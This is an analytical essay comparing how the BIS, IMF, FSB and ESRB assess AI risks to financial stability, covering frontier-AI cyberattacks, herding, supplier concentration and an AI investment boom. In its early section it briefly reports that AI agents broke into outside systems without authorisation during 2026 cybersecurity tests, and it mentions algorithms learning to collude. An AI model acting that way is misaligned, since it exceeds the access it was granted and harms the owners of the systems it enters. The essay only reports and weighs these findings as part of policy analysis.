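Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI is unusually well suited to attacking computers because each step produces an error message, a log or some other signal that the model can learn from. They estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. The last figure is only the price of running a cheap model for that many tokens, and the paper doesn't show that such a model would complete the attack.

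Success in a simulation also doesn't prove that a model could take over a bank whose security staff are watching. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury nevertheless warned that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026), which takes its title from a warning by the FSB's chair, reports that AI agents also broke into outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

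### What it offers defenders

Banks and software companies can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The clearest sign that this works is that monthly security fixes for the web browser Firefox rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Published reports of critical flaws in all kinds of software have risen too, from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and Aldasoro and colleagues note that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. But such slow growth can't easily explain a doubling within months, so AI probably contributed.

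Finding a software flaw makes users safer only once they have installed the fix. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the vendor privately and often allow it up to 90 days to prepare a fix. After the flaw became public, attackers traditionally needed more time to turn it into a working attack. The ESRB warns that frontier AI can cut the gap between the first attack and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. The fix can also help attackers, because it shows which part of the program was weak.

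Banks can't install every fix immediately, because an untested change may break the systems it is meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the incident cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. Many banks also run old systems that weren't designed to withstand modern attacks, and some depend on vendors that are slow to release fixes.

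Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one way in, while a bank must always protect every system. The ESRB expects attackers to benefit more from AI in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more eventually. That seems plausible for a browser with a large team behind it. A small bank with old software could wait much longer to benefit, because it has to pay for much the same tools and specialists as a large bank on a smaller income.

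Banks also have an incentive to search too little for flaws in widely used software and wait for others to find them. A bank that finds a flaw pays the whole cost of the search, but every other user shares the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore argue for coordinated searches and shared information, and they want defenders to receive the strongest models before attackers do. Early access arrangements can be fragile, as the suspension of Anthropic's programme shows.

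### From a successful attack to a financial crisis

No known cyberattack has threatened the financial system as a whole. The ESRB wrote in July 2026 that most past incidents had harmed individual institutions without impairing the wider system. It attributed this to three conditions: attacks rarely succeed, they seldom overlap, and advanced, coordinated ones are expensive. Frontier AI could weaken all three, and a flaw in software that many banks use could let one method of attack work against all of them. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) calls the resulting increase in potential damage a larger "blast radius".

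In the ESRB's mildest hypothetical scenario, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and the authorities have to wind down or rescue one bank, but the rest of the system keeps working. An attack on a clearing house would be harder to contain. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee that trades go through, and few other firms could take over their work at short notice.

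Attackers could also contribute to a bank run by frightening depositors. A customer who can't log in doesn't know whether the bank has a technical fault or has lost the money, so the safest response is to withdraw as soon as the app works again. AI-generated messages or a fake video of the bank's chief executive could add to the alarm, even if the attackers never got into the bank's systems.

David Omand, a former British intelligence chief, told a Bank of England conference in November 2026 that efforts to destabilise the financial system were increasingly likely, as Popowicz (2026) reports in *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*. An attacker with that aim might prefer to corrupt records quietly instead of shutting systems down. A bank can resume business once it restores service after an outage like Amazon's, but if someone has altered its account balances, it must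 first establish which ones are correct, and other banks may refuse to deal with it until it has.

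## How do the BIS warnings compare with those of the FSB and IMF?

The BIS, the IMF and the FSB warned about much the same dangers in 2024 but called for different responses. The BIS wanted central banks to share data and AI tools. The IMF wanted stronger safeguards in financial markets, while the FSB first wanted better information on how financial firms use AI.

The IMF published *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024 as a chapter of its Global Financial Stability Report. It covers only capital markets. The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2024, covers the whole financial sector. The FSB groups its warnings under four headings: third-party dependencies, market correlations, cyber risk, and a broad category for model risk, data quality and governance. The BIS and IMF warnings fit fairly well under these headings.

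| Risk | BIS, June 2024 | IMF, October 2024 | FSB, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Firms using the same algorithms could worsen runs and fire sales | AI trading strategies could react alike to a shock, or shut down | Common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together |
| Supplier concentration | A failure of, or attack on, one of a few AI developers could harm the firms that rely on it | A few suppliers dominate computing power and language models | Firms also depend on specialised hardware and cloud services |
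| Cyber risk | Better phishing and malware, and attacks on AI models | Fraud, and false stories on social media that move prices | More frequent and more damaging attacks, with more points of entry |
| Opacity | Unexplained decisions add to legal risks | Traders' models could interact unpredictably, and trading could shift to hedge funds and other non-banks | Models that are hard to explain and training data that are hard to check |

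### The evidence behind the warnings

In its account of herding, the IMF warns that AI trading programs could shut down during an event they weren't prepared for, a danger missing from the BIS's account. If those programs normally buy from anyone who wants to sell, losing them as buyers can make prices collapse, even if no model has generated a recommendation to sell.

The IMF therefore proposed adjusting circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves, and reviewing margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. A sudden demand for more margin can deepen a fall in prices, because traders may have to sell assets to raise the cash. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), an article based on the chapter, adds the resilience of clearing houses to the list. The BIS offered no comparable remedy for herding beyond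 its hope for early warning indicators.

The IMF also interviewed investment firms, banks, AI vendors and academics, and their answers partly undercut the fear of herding. Most firms were extending methods they already used, and most were uncomfortable with AI that traded without human oversight. Funds in which AI chooses the portfolio held less than $1 billion. The IMF concluded that bigger changes were a concern for the medium to long term, although those it interviewed expected more sophisticated AI in trading decisions within three to five years. Firms have a reason to tell an official body that people remain in charge, so the interviews are better evidence of what firms found acceptable in 2024 than of how they would behave under competition.

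Even the extent of AI adoption in finance was uncertain. The FSB cited a British survey figure of 72% for machine learning adoption in 2022, close to the BIS's 70% for AI, but 58% of the firms approached hadn't replied and the sample leaned towards large ones. In an American survey in 2024, less than 7% of financial firms used any of five AI technologies to produce goods or services. The survey questions differed, but the gap between the results is too wide to say confidently how much of finance relies on AI. The FSB suspected that some firms exaggerated their use of AI because they wanted to be seen adopting it.

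The FSB reported that 66% of the foundation models (general-purpose models that other developers can adapt) released in 2023 were open source, up from 33% in 2021. This increase doesn't show that banks depend less on closed suppliers, because it doesn't measure how widely each model is used. A bank whose payments depend on a popular closed model is no safer because dozens of little-used open models exist. The IMF's proposals were more practical. It suggested that regulated firms map the data, models and infrastructure they depend on, and that authorities agree on which AI suppliers are critical.

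The BIS and the IMF meant different things by opacity. The BIS's concern was mainly legal, while the IMF worried more about not knowing who was trading and what they were using. The IMF wanted non-banks to identify themselves and disclose relevant information about their AI. This would matter most for hedge funds, because supervisors can already question banks about their models.

The FSB also raised concerns about misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. The closest equivalent in the BIS chapter is the warning about algorithms that learn to collude without being instructed to.

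### A community of practice for central banks

The main recommendation in the BIS chapter was for central banks to form a "community of practice" to share knowledge, data, good practices and AI tools. They would buy commercial data and train staff together, and publish code for others to use. They could also share models already adapted to central banking, which would be especially useful to small institutions that can't afford their own. Central banks could also work on a model together without exchanging confidential data.

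Central banks struggle to match private salaries for AI specialists, and commercial data had become much more expensive. An outside model is usually cheaper at first, but the BIS warned that relying on a few suppliers could eventually affect central banks' ability to do their jobs.

Cooperation of this kind would make central banks better informed, but it wouldn't change what private firms do. A supervisor with an excellent shared model still needs the power to make a fund borrow less or a bank find a second supplier. The BIS also didn't discuss the risk that many central banks using the same warning model would all miss the same problem, much like private firms that share a risk model.

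### From diagnosis to monitoring

The FSB also made cautious recommendations in 2024. It suggested that authorities fill gaps in their data, check whether existing rules were adequate and improve their ability to supervise AI. South Africa, which led the G20 in 2025, then asked the FSB to explain how authorities could monitor AI.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. The authorities also used different definitions of AI. Some firms classified a purchased model that they had modified as a supplier's model, while others counted it as their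 own, so two firms that depended equally on suppliers could give opposite answers.

The BIS, FSB and IMF all put herding near the centre of their warnings, but it was the risk that supervisors measured least. Many authorities asked about outside suppliers, cyber incidents or the governance of models, while only a few collected information on whether AI was making markets move together. Authorities told the FSB that they found it hard to separate AI's part in such movements from other causes.

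The FSB proposed direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, and proxies, which offer indirect clues. Patents are one proxy. The largest American banks had filed more than 1,400 AI-related applications in ten years, but banks don't necessarily use the inventions they patent. For suppliers, the FSB suggested checking how critical a service is, how concentrated its market is and how easily a firm could replace it. It noted that some technology companies now sell both AI models and the computing power needed to run them, so a bank may find it harder to switch than a list of competing models suggests.

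In June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for AI. Like the FSB's other work, the practices would not bind its members.

The FSB's tone became more urgent in August 2026, after AI models proved able to find and exploit software flaws. According to the FSB (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk was the most immediate concern. According to the FSB's web page for the letter, he warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. The IMF was also focusing on cyberattacks by then, as its 2026 warning about a growing "blast radius" showed.

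Bailey asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks and to strengthen the suppliers they share. He also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models. That request goes well beyond the FSB's earlier advice because it concerns AI developers, and financial supervisors don't oversee most of them. The FSB promised only to consider what it could do within its mandate.

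### What the BIS chapter left out

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a December 2025 report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, ranked 11 features of AI by their importance for risks to the whole financial system. The difficulty of monitoring AI came first, followed by concentration among suppliers and the use of similar models. Malicious uses, including cyberattacks, came seventh. Bailey's letter put cyber risk first eight months later, but the two judgements can be compatible because the most immediate danger may not be the largest.

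Excessive trust, fourth on the list, is largely missing from the BIS chapter. When a model performs well in calm years, its users can come to take more risk and check its output less, so they depend on it most just before conditions change. The BIS instead cited a survey in which American households trusted generative AI less than human services, especially in banking. The survey doesn't contradict the warning about excessive trust, because a customer may distrust a chatbot while a trading desk relies too heavily on a model that has made money.

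Cecchetti and colleagues also pointed to unclear legal responsibility. If a court held an AI supplier liable for bad advice, or ruled that it had no right to its training data, the decision could affect every firm using its model at once. They treated leverage as one of the five basic sources of systemic risk, whereas the BIS's paragraph on stability didn't mention it.

Their proposals are much closer to ordinary financial regulation than the BIS's community of practice is. They include changing banks' capital and liquidity requirements, updating the rules on market abuse, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI suppliers bear some of the losses they cause. They give no figure for how much any requirement should rise, and the data gaps the FSB found would make it hard to choose one.

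### An AI investment boom is a different risk

A bank that doesn't use AI can still lose money if AI earns less than investors expect. It may have lent to a company that builds data centres, or to a fund that borrowed to buy shares in AI companies.

In the 2024 chapter, the BIS described a "gold rush" and put worldwide spending on AI at more than $150 billion in 2023. It treated this spending as a boost to the economy and didn't consider what would happen if the returns disappointed. In *Good AI, bad for banks?* (2025), Stefan Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, compared texts by the BIS, IMF, FSB, Bank of England and European Central Bank (ECB) and found that none explored the financial consequences of AI failing to deliver the expected returns. Cecchetti and colleagues mentioned the high valuations of AI companies only in a single footnote.

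Kerbl said such a disappointment could reach the financial system in two ways. Banks and funds would lose money on the shares and debt they hold, and households would spend less because their savings had shrunk. He noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to invest more than $200 billion in 2025, although not all of it was for AI. He wanted authorities to find out who was financing the boom, since a loss does less damage to investors who can absorb it than to heavily indebted ones.

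By August 2026 this had become a prominent concern. Bailey's letter warned that the combination of growing stock market leverage, high valuations and optimism about AI could make a market fall worse. Funds that had borrowed to buy AI shares might then have to sell for the same reason as the ten banks in the earlier example, even if no trading algorithm was involved.

The two kinds of risk can move in opposite directions. If AI works well, firms will hand more decisions to it and depend more on its suppliers, while AI shares hold their value. If AI disappoints, firms will rely on it less but investors will lose money. Lenders could suffer even if AI succeeds, because, as Kerbl pointed out, very rapid progress could put companies out of business and leave workers unable to repay their loans. Larger capital buffers would help banks absorb losses from either source, but better cyber defences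 wouldn't stop share prices from falling.

The risks could also combine, with a financial loss causing an operational failure. If an AI supplier ran out of money after a crash, it might stop running the models its customers rely on.

### How much does the agreement prove?

Model opacity, herding and cyber risk appeared in all five texts that Kerbl compared, and supplier concentration was the other main shared concern. The five institutions' agreement is stronger evidence if each reached its view separately.

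If one warning doubles the odds that a risk is real, five such warnings based on independent evidence would multiply the odds by 32, while five based on the same evidence would only double them.

The institutions are far from independent of one another. The BIS and the IMF are members of the FSB, and the BIS hosts the FSB's staff in Basel. Bailey chairs the FSB and is also Governor of the Bank of England. Many central banks and regulators take part in several of these bodies, so an official may help write a warning at one and encounter it again at another.

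They also draw on each other's work. The FSB's 2024 report cites the BIS chapter, Perez-Cruz and Shin's logic puzzle study and the BIS research on programmers at Ant Group. Its passage on artificial data repeats a BIS endnote about losing information on rare events almost word for word, without citing the BIS there. In 2025 the FSB used the IMF's interviews and patent data as examples of monitoring. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) summarised the FSB's report for supervisors. Cecchetti and colleagues listed the BIS, IMF and FSB texts among earlier work on the subject.

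The BIS chapter cites no FSB report and draws on the IMF only for economic data and research on jobs. It came out before the FSB and IMF texts, so it can't have copied its warning from them. But it took its table of risks from a working paper by BIS economists and outside academics, the same paper that Kerbl used to represent the BIS.

Kerbl doubted that AI would make herding much worse. Investors start with different holdings and appetites for risk, and a better model should take those differences into account. Each trade also moves the price, which makes the next identical trade less attractive. This is a good argument about investors who are free to choose, but it is weaker for indebted ones, because a lower price may force them to sell more.

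He was also sceptical about the danger from supplier concentration. If every bank had to pay more for AI, customers would suffer but the financial system might be no less stable. This argument covers higher prices, but not the risk of many banks losing the same service at once.

Kerbl added his own evidence by examining how bank shares moved with the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and how they moved after four AI releases between 2022 and early 2025, including GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. American banks showed no clear effect. Large European banks gained slightly when Nvidia rose, while small European banks lost value after the releases. Four events are a very small sample, and share prices reflect expected profits, not the chance of a crisis. Still, the pattern fits the ECB's concern that AI may favour banks that are already too big to fail, a concern that receives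 little attention in the BIS chapter.
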